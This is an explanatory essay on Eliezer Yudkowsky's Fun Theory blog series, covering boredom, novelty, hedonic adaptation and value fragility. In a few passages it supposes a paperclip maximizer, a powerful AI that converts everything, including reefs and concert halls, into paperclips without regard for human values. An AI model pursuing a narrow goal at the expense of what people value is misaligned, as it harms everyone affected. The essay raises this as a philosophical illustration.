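# The Fun Theory essays: what a worthwhile posthuman future would contain

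## What the essays are and the question they set out to answer

The Fun Theory essays are a series of about thirty blog posts, a few of them fiction, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what a very long and very capable life would have to contain for people to want to live it. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, published them between December 2008 and early February 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. They are now on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded soon afterwards. He calls the subject Fun Theory, and uses "fun" broadly to include challenge, friendship, discovery and perhaps even some pain.

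In *Ends*, his introduction to one part of a later book of Yudkowsky's essays, Bensinger describes the aim as working out an ideal vision of the future, down to the adventures people would go on and the music they would compose. He also explains that "utopia" comes from the Greek for "non-place", while "eutopia" means "good place". Yudkowsky uses "Eutopia" for a future that really is good to live in, as opposed to a utopia that only sounds good. For example, a city where nobody ever has to work sounds good, but whether it is good to live in depends on how its citizens spend their time.

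### The order of publication

Two posts came before the main run. "Not Taking Over the World" (15 December 2008) raised the question of what a person would do with unlimited power. "Visualizing Eutopia" (16 December) argued that a good future is hard to imagine but worth trying to imagine anyway. The main run opened the next day with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" and continued until 23 January 2009. Yudkowsky then wrote a guide to the series (25 January) and a condensed version, *31 Laws of Fun* (26 January). He followed these with "Value is Fragile" (29 January), on what happens if an AI's goals leave out part of what people care about, and an eight-part novella, "Three Worlds Collide", which he serialised from 30 January.

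| Dates | Pieces | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 December 2008 | "Not Taking Over the World"; "Visualizing Eutopia" | Preludes |
| 17–22 December | "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun"; "High Challenge"; "Complex Novelty"; "Sensual Experience"; "Living By Your Own Strength" | Novelty, difficulty, doing things for oneself |
| 25–31 December | "Harmful Options"; "Devil's Offers"; "Nonperson Predicates"; "Nonsentient Optimizers"; "Can't Unbirth a Child"; "Amputation of Destiny"; "Dunbar's Function" | Choice, newly made minds, life beside stronger minds |
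| 2–8 January 2009 | "Free to Optimize"; "The Uses of Fun (Theory)"; "Growing Up is Hard"; "Changing Emotions"; "Emotional Involvement"; "Serious Stories" | Stable rules, altered minds, pain |
| 11–16 January | "Continuous Improvement"; "Eutopia is Scary"; "Building Weirdtopia"; "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises"; "Seduced by Imagination" | Improvement over time, and how to picture it |
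| 18–23 January | "In Praise of Boredom"; "Sympathetic Minds"; "Interpersonal Entanglement"; "Failed Utopia #4-2"; "Higher Purpose" | Boredom, sympathy, love, purpose |
| 25–26 January | The guide; *31 Laws of Fun* | Summaries |
| 29 January – 6 February | "Value is Fragile"; "Three Worlds Collide" | AI goals; the novella |

The boundary of the series is a little arbitrary. LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 essays, from the "Prolegomena" to "Higher Purpose". It includes "Nonperson Predicates" but omits "Nonsentient Optimizers" and "Can't Unbirth a Child", which were published within two days of it and deal with the same problem of when a machine's inner workings amount to a person.

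### The complaint that paradise would be dull

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that the future he hoped for would be unbearable. LessWrong's reference article *Fun Theory* gives two versions of the complaint. One is that people who raise their own intelligence far enough will find every challenge known today boring. The other is that once superhumanly intelligent machines meet every need, people will have nothing left to do. Running out of interesting problems is different from having no reason to work on them, so a good answer to one complaint might not answer the other.

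Yudkowsky associated this complaint with Leon Kass and other members of George W. Bush's President's Council on Bioethics, who argued against extending the human lifespan much beyond its traditional limit. He also cites the novelist Susan Ertz's quip that millions long for immortality without knowing how to fill a wet Sunday afternoon. Philosophers had found flaws in the arguments of Kass and his colleagues, but Yudkowsky thought this insufficient because showing that an argument is faulty does not produce a counterexample, and Ertz's line would still sound right to anyone who cannot think how to spend the afternoon.

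Some unappealing visions of the future came from Yudkowsky's own side. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, had imagined superintelligences keeping human beings as pets. George Orwell had observed long before that nobody could describe a paradise that ordinary people wanted to enter. In a later post, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky says that descriptions of utopia still come out dull, because they lack conflict, and also homogeneous and alien.

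*Singularity Fun Theory*, a separate page on Yudkowsky's website, lists more worries of this kind. Would people need artificial danger to enjoy themselves? Is direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centre the highest form of existence? Would people have to remove whatever makes them find repetition tedious, so that they could happily carve table legs for a thousand years, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*? Few people would want that last solution, which is a difficulty for the view that boredom is merely a technical problem.

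Whether full automation would make human life empty depends on why people do things. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because it helps them get something else. Someone who takes a train to see an old friend wants the ticket instrumentally and the friend's company terminally. If people value effort only for its results, a machine that supplies the results takes nothing away. But if they also value at least some kinds of effort for their own sake, as Yudkowsky held, the machine removes part of what made their lives good.

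Yudkowsky also offered an explanation of why humans have so many terminal values. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of genes, but it did not give people a desire for copies of their genes. It gave them hunger, curiosity, affection, pride and many other drives, which they now satisfy for their own sake. He calls this collection of drives godshatter, a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. For example, the taste for sweetness once steered our ancestors towards calories, but people now indulge it with calorie-free sweeteners.

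### How the "Prolegomena" goes about it

In the "Prolegomena", Yudkowsky complains that people usually raise the question of eternal boredom and then leave it unanswered. Before trying to answer it, he addresses some mistakes that spoil such attempts. *Seq Rerun Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, a summary from a later group rereading of his posts, describes them briefly.

People tend to judge a paradise by how it sounds when they first hear about it. "You'll never have to work again" is splendid news to an exhausted peasant, but much of its appeal lies in the contrast with exhaustion, and in *31 Laws of Fun* Yudkowsky suggests that the peasant might not be having much fun two months later. So he asks the reader to picture a typical day for someone who has had time to adapt, perhaps ten years in. The test is useful partly because it applies to both optimists and pessimists. It would make many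 of the promises of technology enthusiasts less appealing, and it should also ease some of the gloom, since people who dread the end of all necessary work are probably picturing the first day without it rather than a typical day years later.

People also fill paradise with things they think they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is the Christian Heaven. Singing hymns forever does not sound like much fun, but nobody can say so because believers are supposed to enjoy worship. One reader of *31 Laws of Fun*, an agnostic who had spent two years at Bible college, objected that the hymns come from an earlier chapter of Revelation than the description of the heavenly city, and that nothing there makes singing the only activity. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was criticising the popular picture of Heaven. That seems a fair defence, and the general point also applies to plenty of secular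 utopias, which contain more committee meetings, wholesome exercise and improving lectures than their authors would want.

Yudkowsky's remaining step is to argue, on philosophical grounds, that human values have no supernatural source, so people can reasonably investigate what they want, and no outside authority has decreed that the future of humanity must not be fun. This removes the suspicion that the inquiry is frivolous or impious, but it does not provide a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

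In the guide, which LessWrong wiki contributor PeerInfinity copied to the wiki, Yudkowsky says his arguments rest on a question to the reader: "On reflection, don't you think this is what you would actually want". The answer depends on what the essays call metamorals, the standards by which people judge and revise their own moral views. A person who notices a streak of bloodlust in himself, and on reflection would rather be without it, is using metamorals. The method is useful only to the extent that people agree after reflection. If two people reflect carefully and still want different futures, each can answer Yudkowsky's question, but the method offers no way to choose between their answers. Several of the later essays run into this problem.

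### What Yudkowsky wanted the theory for

In "The Uses of Fun (Theory)" (2 January 2009) and again in the guide, Yudkowsky explains why he thought the subject deserved a month of his time. In the guide he starts with the boredom objection, which he says conservatives treat as a knockdown argument against longer lives and occasionally against the whole Enlightenment hope of a better future.

The essays are also concerned with hope. Yudkowsky argues that if every picture of the future looks like a terrible place to live, people will not work to bring it about or sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. A worthwhile project then loses value because too few people join it. He offers no evidence that bleak pictures have had this effect, so the claim rests on its plausibility. He also saw a danger in dwelling on better futures, and he advises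 thinking vaguely about the future's hopes, thinking specifically about the past's horrors, and spending most of one's time in the present. *31 Laws of Fun* gives instructions for imagining much better worlds, but it ends with a warning that doing so in detail "may suck out your soul like an emotional vacuum cleaner". This suggests that he took the motivational effects to be real but not reliably good.

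The religious use of Fun Theory is to answer theodicies, which try to justify God's permitting evil. They respond to an old argument, which tradition credits to Epicurus, that there would be no evil if a god were both able and willing to prevent it. A common theodicy is that hardship teaches responsibility and self-reliance, which will persuade anyone who can only imagine the alternative as a sterile world of comfort. Yudkowsky replies that even if the world ought to foster self-reliance, it is still badly made, because a person who permanently loses both legs when someone else's car hits them has not gained in self-reliance. His argument requires only one clear improvement by the believer's own standard, not knowledge of what the best possible world looks like.

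This is a good argument against theodicies that justify suffering by its benefits to the sufferer. Yudkowsky calls it the "fully general" reply to theodicy, which is too strong. A believer can agree that the victim gained nothing and still say that God permits the crash because real freedom for drivers must include the freedom to drive badly. That defence raises its own difficulties, such as why one person's freedom must mean that another loses their legs, but a better account of the good life does not settle them.

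The use of Fun Theory that matters most for the later essays concerns artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky says we learn that eudaimonia is complicated by working out what a good life needs. Eudaimonia is a life that goes well as a whole, which includes more than pleasant feelings. Someone who spends a hard decade raising children and learning the cello may have more of it than someone who spends the decade on a perfect sedative. An extreme example of pleasure alone is orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else. If only pleasure counted, a galaxy of orgasmium would be a perfect outcome. Most people recoil from the idea, which is some evidence that they want other things as well, though a convinced hedonist will call that reaction a prejudice.

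Yudkowsky thought that people underrate this complexity when they imagine a future without human beings. They remove a few obviously human details, such as enjoying peanut butter, but still picture minds that appreciate beauty, take satisfaction in finishing a task and get tired of repetition. Those traits seem universal because they have no obvious connection to the human body. His counterexample is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined powerful AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would place no value on novelty, challenge or happiness, and would turn a coral reef or a concert hall into paperclips.

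Yudkowsky therefore saw a need for Friendly AI, the essays' term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. Such an AI might be able to rewire everyone to be content, but it would not do so, because people on reflection would not want it. Friendliness in this sense does not require feelings. The essays also consider a nonsentient optimizer, a powerful problem-solving system that might design a cure for malaria without having any experiences.

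In the guide, Yudkowsky argues that a galaxy controlled by an AI with a randomly chosen goal would very probably be worthless. This does not imply value fragility, the claim that leaving out one part of human values can remove nearly all the worth of a future. For instance, an AI that cared about everything people care about except boredom would be very different from a random one, but it might still replay a single excellent experience forever. Value fragility needs a separate argument, which Yudkowsky first set out in full in "Value is Fragile", four days after the guide.

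### The condensed version and the book

*31 Laws of Fun* condenses Yudkowsky's advice for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live, and leaves out the background theory. Each law takes a few sentences, usually with the name of the essay behind it. He leaves it to the reader to work out how to satisfy all the laws at once, and says the list is incomplete because he never got round to writing about humour. He also says some of the advice applies only to fiction. For example, a real civilisation might consider abolishing pain, but he thinks a story cannot leave it out. The document is a convenient index to the series, but most of the reasoning is in the other essays.

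Many later readers met Yudkowsky's writing through *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the 2015 book that collects his posts, which includes little of the Fun Theory material. The *Value Theory* contents page on Read the Sequences, an online edition, lists seventeen essays for the relevant part. Four come from the weeks described here: "Sympathetic Minds", "High Challenge", "Serious Stories" and "Value is Fragile". The selection suits the purpose of that part, which Bensinger describes as covering the obstacles to a new theory of value and some features such a theory should have. But it omits the "Prolegomena", as well as "Complex Novelty" and "In Praise of Boredom", which contain much of Yudkowsky's answer to people who said that a very long life would be dull.

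## Whether a very long life would run out of new things

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, the character Peer lives as software and can change his own tastes. He has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he proved new results in group theory, wrote over three hundred comic operas, and studied the brain for 67 years until he thought he understood consciousness. Yudkowsky opens *Complex Novelty* with this passage, which horrifies him. Yudkowsky says he might carve one table leg if it taught him something, but that Peer learned nothing new from carving the last one.

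Yudkowsky thinks Peer had run out of more worthwhile things to do. One reader of the essay disagreed, because in the novel Peer's "exoself", the software that manages his mind, gives him new vocations at random, and the table legs happened to come after the neuroscience. Egan's text supports the reader. But Yudkowsky uses Peer's story to ask whether someone who lived long enough could do every interesting thing and have only the table legs left, and that question does not depend on his reading of the scene.

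### How learning uses up fun

A person can learn a lot from solving their first Rubik's Cube. They discover operators, which are sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest where they were. They may also discover parity: no series of turns can swap only two pieces, so if somebody takes a Cube apart and reassembles it with two pieces exchanged, nobody can solve it by turning. Yudkowsky learned this as a child, after working on and off for months at a Cube that turned out to be in an impossible position.

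The second scrambled Cube may still be difficult, but it is not as startlingly strange as the first. A 4×4×4 Cube, or even a four-dimensional one, probably has nothing to teach as basic as operators and parity. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is fun but uses up fun. An insight makes later problems easier, and a deep insight makes many of them easier at once, so a quick learner gets through a given set of problems sooner than a slow one. This seems to suggest, absurdly, that the cure for Peer is to become so stupid that every table leg is a new challenge. Chimpanzees can happily spend their lives on tasks that a person would find extremely boring.

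But a chimpanzee cannot understand the Cube at all. Yudkowsky calls the range of things that a mind could enjoy its Fun Space, and he thinks a human's is much larger than a chimpanzee's, by more than the difference in brain size would suggest. Fun Space lies between the trivial and the impossible. As people learn, some problems become too easy to be interesting, while others once out of reach become just very hard. Group theory, for example, is easier to invent for somebody who has already solved the Cube. He expects larger and better-designed brains to have the same effect on a bigger scale, since he believes that some insights are closed to any mind below a certain size. Egan, as Yudkowsky reads him, believes that humans can understand anything understandable, which would explain why Egan's characters run out of things to do.

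The number of problems that a mind can represent grows as 2^N, where N is its size in bits. The number worth doing must be far smaller, because many problems teach the same lesson. Yudkowsky argues that even if Fun Space grew only as N², it would contain more fun than anyone could handle. The essay doesn't give numbers, but if N is 10^14, a common rough figure for the synapses in a human brain, then N² is 10^28. A life of 10,000 years lasts about 3 × 10^11 seconds, so somebody who had one new piece of fun every second would leave almost all of it untouched.

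The calculation depends on N², which Yudkowsky offers as a deliberately low guess, and it leaves out the speed of learning. If a mind twice the size has four times as much to enjoy but gets through it four times as fast, it will run out as soon as the smaller mind does. The argument therefore needs the supply of fun to grow faster with intelligence than the speed at which minds use it up. The comparison with chimpanzees is some evidence for this, since humans learn much faster and do not seem to be short of things to learn. But it is only one comparison, and humans live for only about eighty years.

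Another reader raised a problem that I think Yudkowsky's argument does not meet.

If people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, each discovery would be new only once for all of humanity, and learning it the slow way would feel like pretending. The reader doubted that nature contains enough problems for everyone, and could not see why solving some arbitrary mathematical problem was better than turning another table leg. Yudkowsky's estimate covers only a single learner, but a trillion quick learners who share everything would use up the common stock of problems a trillion times faster. Someone else suggested deleting memories so that old pleasures would be new again. That would provide novelty forever, but it would undo the growth that Yudkowsky thinks makes new kinds of fun possible.

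Yudkowsky's own answer is that minds should keep growing. He suspects that in a better-designed existence, intelligence would have to increase at some minimum rate to absorb experience. Someone with five hundred years of friendships and careers behind them needs a mind that can connect those memories, or the memories will become a heap of unrelated facts. In *31 Laws of Fun* he adds that people should not get smarter faster than they can integrate the new intelligence. People growing at this pace would leave each level of intelligence after seeing only a tiny fraction of what it offers. Yudkowsky, who kills every last monster when he plays computer games, calls this "as much tragedy as an improved existence could possibly need".

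### Whether the supply of problems has an end

A growing mind still needs an unlimited supply of deep problems, and there could be only so many ideas like parity. Someone who had learned them all would move on to shallower ones, and finally to facts such as 845 times 109 being 92,105. Yudkowsky replies that any list of known insights must be finite, so a finite list is no reason to think that there are no more to find. For a more positive argument, he turns to the theory of computation.

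A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules whose size depends on the machine's number of states. Some machines run forever. The Busy Beaver number for N states is the largest number of steps that any N-state machine that does stop can take, starting from a blank tape. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed that the five-state number was 47,176,870 but had not proved it. An online collaboration did so in 2024. For six states he gave a lower bound of about 2.5 × 10^2879, and people have since found machines that run for far longer before stopping.

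No single program can compute all these numbers. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any given machine ever stops, by running the machine for the number of steps computed for its size. A machine still running after that would never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell this for every machine. Yudkowsky infers that the champion machines probably keep doing new kinds of things as N grows, in ways that no earlier insight or general summary captures. Someone with unlimited time would eventually see each champion stop, but could never be sure it was the champion.

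Yudkowsky calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, which seems right. The result shows that no finite method will answer every question of this kind, so mathematics cannot be finished. It does not show that the remaining answers are interesting. A long string of coin tosses also has no shorter summary, and few people would want to read one. Yudkowsky anticipates that some readers will not want to study slightly larger Turing machines forever, and says that he has dealt only with how much novelty is available. Watching the later champions stop would also take vastly longer than the universe is likely to allow, unless reality works as it does in Egan's novels.

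In a comment on the guide to the series, Roko raised a related worry that human preferences contain too little information to guide a vast future. A person's tastes have to fit inside a brain, and there are far more ways to arrange a galaxy than a brain could list. Vladimir Nesov answered with the example of pi. A program a few lines long can generate its digits forever without the sequence repeating, so a small specification can determine an unlimited amount of detail.

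This is a good reply to the claim that a little information can settle only a little. Somebody who loves hearing new music needs the taste to recognize good songs when they arrive, but doesn't need next century's songs stored in their head. But the digits of pi are also monotonous, because a reader who knows the program knows everything important about them. Pi shows that a short rule can go on producing detail, and the Busy Beaver numbers show that no single rule can answer every question. Neither example is much evidence about whether people with human tastes would keep finding new things to love.

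### Getting used to good things

Even an endless supply of new things might not help if people stop enjoying them. People get used to improvements, so a new car soon feels ordinary. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, or hedonic adaptation. Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation in "Continuous Improvement" is that natural selection rarely favours an organism for being satisfied with the food and children it already has, so our emotions push us towards the next achievable goal and fade once we reach it.

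The classic evidence is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, which compared 22 winners of major lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were not happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The researchers had predicted both results, reasoning that winning makes ordinary pleasures seem small by contrast, while people gradually get used to the new pleasures the money buys. The paralysed group did not fully return to normal. Yudkowsky puts them about three-quarters of a standard deviation below controls, although he says they had adjusted much better than they expected to.

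The lottery comparison is too small to be strong evidence. With 22 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction, so the study could have missed a substantial gain in happiness. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, used a much better design. They surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players, so that luck decided who got the money. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

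So people seem to adapt more in how they feel than in how they judge their lives. This weakens the idea that every improvement wears off, and with it the idea that a life must improve ever faster to stay good. It is weaker evidence about boredom. One reader of "Continuous Improvement" distinguished boredom, which comes from reading the same book every day, from habituation, which is getting a new book every day and no longer being thrilled. That a lottery winner still values financial security after fifteen years doesn't show whether she would get bored of repeating the same experiences.

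Yudkowsky considers removing the treadmill, at least for good events, but is reluctant because comparison with lesser events may be part of what makes a good event feel good, and because removing the treadmill comes close to tampering with boredom, which he wants to keep. He is much less cautious about the hedonic set point, the level of happiness to which people tend to return. Citing research on identical twins, he says that genes may account for up to 80% of the variation in happiness, and that if better circumstances can't shift the set point much, people should delete it "without a qualm". One reader objected that their low baseline was what made them create things. The 80% figure describes differences between people in their current circumstances, so it doesn't rule out that better circumstances could raise happiness across a whole population. Height is also highly heritable, yet whole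 populations have grown taller as they ate better.

### Steady improvement in a finite world

Yudkowsky prefers to leave minds as they are at first and ask whether the world could improve faster than people adapt to it. According to Weber's law, people notice a change in a stimulus when it is a certain fraction of what was there before. Someone holding a 100-gram weight may notice an extra 5 grams, but would miss the same 5 grams added to 10 kilograms. If happiness works in the same way, a life that keeps getting noticeably better has to improve by a fixed percentage each year, so each year's improvement must be larger than the last.

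Yudkowsky illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose that an orgasm releases a microgram of neurotransmitters, and that each year's best orgasm must be 10% better than the previous year's. In under 1,200 years, the neurotransmitters for a single orgasm would weigh as much as a hundred million suns and collapse into a black hole. A mind that stored pleasure as a 64-bit floating-point number could keep improving at that rate for nearly 7,500 years before the number overflowed. But it is far from clear that a larger number in a brain would make anyone feel better.

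A simpler example, which is not in the essay, leaves out the biology. Suppose a life feels 1% better each year, and the matter available to support it grows as the cube of the time elapsed, because it is proportional to the volume people can reach at a fixed speed. Both quantities start at 1 in the first year.

| Year | Felt quality, rising 1% a year | Reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1,000,000 |
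| 1,000 | 21,000 | 10^9 |
| 2,340 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^43 | 10^12 |

The volume stays well ahead for more than two thousand years. By year 10,000, each unit of volume would have to support about 10^31 times as much felt quality as at the start. A slower rate of improvement only delays the crossing, because growth at any fixed percentage eventually overtakes growth at any fixed power of time.

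In his own version, Yudkowsky assumes that value grows as the cube of brain size and that people demand 2% more each year. Brains must then grow tenfold every 350 years, and a single mind would use up the roughly 10^80 atoms of the observable universe in about 28,000 years. He notes that the result depends on whether there is a limit to the value a given amount of matter can hold. Hanson had pointed out that 2% interest over 12,000 years multiplies wealth by more than a googol (10^100). When Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe has fewer atoms than that, Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom.

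Hanson is right that there is no such law for prices, but the case is weaker for experiences. A finite brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, so its state can noticeably improve only a finite number of times before it reaches the best one. Yudkowsky grants that a small memory card listing the first 10,000 Busy Beaver machines might be worth more to a mathematician than the rest of the universe, but he doubts that anyone could enjoy it without unlimited computing power.

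Steady proportional improvement therefore has to stop at some point, unless physics is very different from what we think, but life could still keep getting better. A life whose quality grew with the reachable volume would improve by about 3% in its hundredth year and 0.03% in its ten-thousandth. That would satisfy the law in *31 Laws of Fun* that an individual's life should get better and better, because the law sets no rate. Yudkowsky also says that if minds can live well by growing by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, they could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology, with room for children. By Weber's law, however, people might not notice the later improvements. Much depends on whether they need to notice them. The Swedish results give some reason for optimism, since those winners stayed more satisfied without winning again every year.

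Yudkowsky is torn about the prospect of a finite limit. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, so he wonders whether fulfilling every goal he can now concretely picture should be enough, and whether the death of some galaxy-sized later self should scare him. But he still hopes "like hell" that physics will turn out to allow real immortality, and says he has lost neither hope nor despair. If immortality is impossible, he would at least like to find out.

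### Looking forward without knowing

"Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises" argues that people should not know in advance every way their lives will improve. Yudkowsky complains about a computer game that showed him, from the start, every ability his character could later acquire. He got all the good news at once and was left comparing his weak character with the one he might have later. He then imagines two worlds in which people gain the same new abilities as they age, one where everybody discusses the abilities openly and one where older people refuse to talk about some of them. He thinks the second world gives people more reason to stay alive, because they want to find out what happens next. In his view, people need to experience frequent but irregular good surprises, which justify them in expecting more without knowing what they will be.

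He admits he cannot think of a good experiment to support this, and many readers disagreed, including several game designers. Players who choose abilities without knowing where they lead often regret it, and planning and anticipation are also part of the fun. One reader pointed out that games which surprise the player with new abilities, such as the Zelda and Metroid series, generally do so where the player has no choice to make. Another said that the information people hide is usually bad news.

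These objections count heavily against the older people who refuse to talk. A young person deciding between two careers needs to know what each is like, and keeping it from them takes away some control over their life. Yudkowsky's argument about growing minds allows for a better kind of surprise that needs no secrecy. If a mind can't understand some insights until it is large enough, nobody can spoil them in advance. An older and cleverer friend could honestly tell you that the next century will be wonderful and answer all your questions, but you would still have to get there to understand what they meant.

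## Boredom as something worth keeping

People need an endless supply of new things only if they tire of old ones, so those who could edit their own minds, like Peer with his table legs, might remove their boredom instead. In a LessWrong discussion called *against against boredom*, one participant objected that this would make people feel better without improving their well-being. Another argument was Chesterton's fence, the rule that nobody should take down a fence before finding out why it was put up. The person who favoured removing boredom accepted this, but only as a reason to wait.

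Yudkowsky's objection in *In Praise of Boredom* (18 January 2009) would still apply after any amount of waiting. He thinks boredom is part of what makes a future good. Though he calls listing the most important human qualities a fool's errand, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He says the future would lose most of its expected value if it lost any one of them. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities.

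Consciousness is probably the easiest of the three to defend, since without it nobody would be there to enjoy a galaxy full of activity. Boredom is a more surprising choice because it is unpleasant. Yudkowsky values the preference for new things that causes it, and people who could act on that preference would rarely feel bored.

### Which repetitions should be boring

People repeat the same breathing motions for decades, and nobody wants to get bored with them. Yudkowsky thinks that playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever, by contrast, ought to be boring, even if the pixels change colour slightly on each attempt. In "Complex Novelty" he had suggested that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it teaches no new insights. Breathing teaches none either, so that rule needs exceptions.

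Yudkowsky makes two exceptions to the value of boredom. The first is for things so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, and that more interesting activities depend on, as thinking depends on breathing and cell division. The second is for things so general that someone can do them forever without doing the same specific thing twice, and that are also closely tied to the person's identity or values. His main example is reasoning. He imagines a physicist who is discovering the true laws of nature but gets bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the anonymous message board 4chan. Caring about sentient minds is another example. Novelty belongs between these extremes, in the games, problems, music and careers that fill a life.

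Yudkowsky illustrates the upper exception with a nightmare about a conscious version of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. At first the program can't see its own workings, and it is never bored, because it meets new opponents, invents new plans and finds that no two games look alike. Then it becomes able to watch its own code run, and sees that in every position it has called the same evaluator, sorted the moves with the same routine and extended the best one by a step. Yudkowsky has a "small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence fully would make his own life repetitive in the same way. Every new situation would be one more occasion for being intelligent, and he would have to choose between eternal boredom and deleting the knowledge, along with all the memories that led to it.

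He does not expect this to happen. He already knows in outline how a mind should learn from evidence, and he still enjoys learning. A mind that can edit itself could also reasonably exempt its basic methods from boredom, or stop noticing them. The nightmare shows that almost any activity looks repetitive if you describe it abstractly enough, so a sensible kind of boredom has to work at a particular level of description. One reader found the fear unconvincing, and asked whether a magician loses interest because he knows how every trick works, or a musician because she can analyze a Bach partita. These examples are a reason not to worry about the nightmare, and they fit Yudkowsky's principle, since the musician is interested in the music, not the general rules of harmony.

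Several readers wanted a simpler rule, and one suggested that people don't get bored with things they do without attention, as a means to something else. This covers breathing, the mechanics of thought, pressing the jump button in *Mario* and driving a car. It doesn't cover the values at the top, such as caring about other people, which is not a means to anything else. Yudkowsky's version is weak in a different way because he does not say where the middle begins. Two people can agree with his principle and still disagree about whether a lifetime of chess is one activity or thousands.

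He also says that human boredom probably doesn't work this way now, and that it responds to cruder things such as predictability and effort. He is describing how boredom should work in the long run, which is a claim about what people would want on reflection.

### Exploring and exploiting

Someone who moves to a new town and eats out every Friday can return to the best restaurant found so far (exploiting) or try an unfamiliar one (exploring). Exploring usually means a worse dinner that evening, but a good discovery improves every later Friday. Exploring is therefore worth most at the start, when the diner knows little and has many Fridays left. On the last Friday before leaving town, it is worth nothing, except to someone who enjoys surprises. Yudkowsky wonders in passing whether this is why people seem to tolerate repetition better as they get older.

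Human boredom probably evolved because it made our ancestors explore. Yudkowsky warns against inferring that every intelligent agent will get bored, because boredom is only one way to make an agent explore. He says a steady trickle of new things has become a terminal value for people, one of the many values evolution left us, which he calls godshatter.

A paperclip maximizer would not want a sense of boredom. At first it would devote many resources to research into harvesting matter and making paperclips, because any improvement would increase its output for a very long time. As the research yielded less, it would do less of it. Throughout, it would use the best method found so far, and eventually it would do almost nothing but repeat that method, without getting bored.

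The bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that one machine pays out on 50% of plays and another on 60%, and a learner who doesn't know the rates must choose a machine again and again. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a limit on how little exploring a learner can get away with if it is to do well whatever the true rates are. Over n choices, when n is large, it must try the worse machine at least about ln(n)/D times. Here D measures how easy it is to tell the machines apart:

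D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

Good methods come close to this minimum in the long run, which gives these approximate figures.

| Choices | Times the worse machine is tried | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 680 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,350 | 1 in 740 million |

The learner never stops exploring, but the share of its time spent exploring tends to zero. In a million choices, exploring loses it only about 68 wins out of some 600,000. With more options, the share takes longer to fall but still tends to zero. If one of a thousand machines pays out on 60% of plays and the rest on 50%, the learner needs at least about a million exploratory trials in a billion choices, which is only 0.1%.

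Yudkowsky is right about this kind of case. A learner designed only to win will end up playing one machine almost all the time, and a person in its place would be desperate for something else to do.

### Whether curiosity comes free with intelligence

One reader objected that boredom is a universal instrumental value. On this view, boredom is the tendency to avoid looking in the same place repeatedly while most of the space is unexplored, and any efficient searcher has it. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer would stop being bored only because it has run out of useful things to find. If this is right, nobody needs to build boredom into a machine, because any machine good enough at reaching its goals will acquire it.

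The reply works well if the world keeps changing. The bandit figures are for machines with fixed payout rates. Suppose the neglected machine is normally worse by 0.1, but about once in every million choices it becomes better by 0.1, and the learner needs around 100 tries to notice. If the learner spends a share s of its choices on testing, it loses 0.1 × s per choice to the tests. Each change takes about 100/s choices to detect, which adds an average loss of 0.1 × 0.0001/s per choice. The total loss is smallest when s is 1%. That is about 15 times as much exploring as the fixed machines required over a million choices, and the share would not shrink however long the learner had been playing. Faster changes would require more exploring.

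Rivals can have the same effect. A company that has found the best product cannot keep making it unchanged if its competitors are studying it, and a predator's hunting method stops working once its prey adapt. A later critic of Yudkowsky argued that parrots, dogs and people, which live fairly long and have to learn, suffer from monotony, while spiders and sea urchins appear not to. He concluded that continued competition would be enough to preserve boredom. But some contests don't reward invention. In rock-paper-scissors, the unbeatable strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A player could stay unpredictable this way for a million years without learning anything after the first day.

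The reply fails in a settled environment, which a sufficiently powerful agent might well create. If it had no rivals and had worked out the physics relevant to its goal, it would have little reason to keep exploring. The Busy Beaver numbers suggest that mathematics never runs out of problems, but a paperclip maximizer cares only about problems whose solutions would produce more paperclips, and those may run out. So whether competition would preserve curiosity depends partly on whether the competition lasts, which nobody knows.

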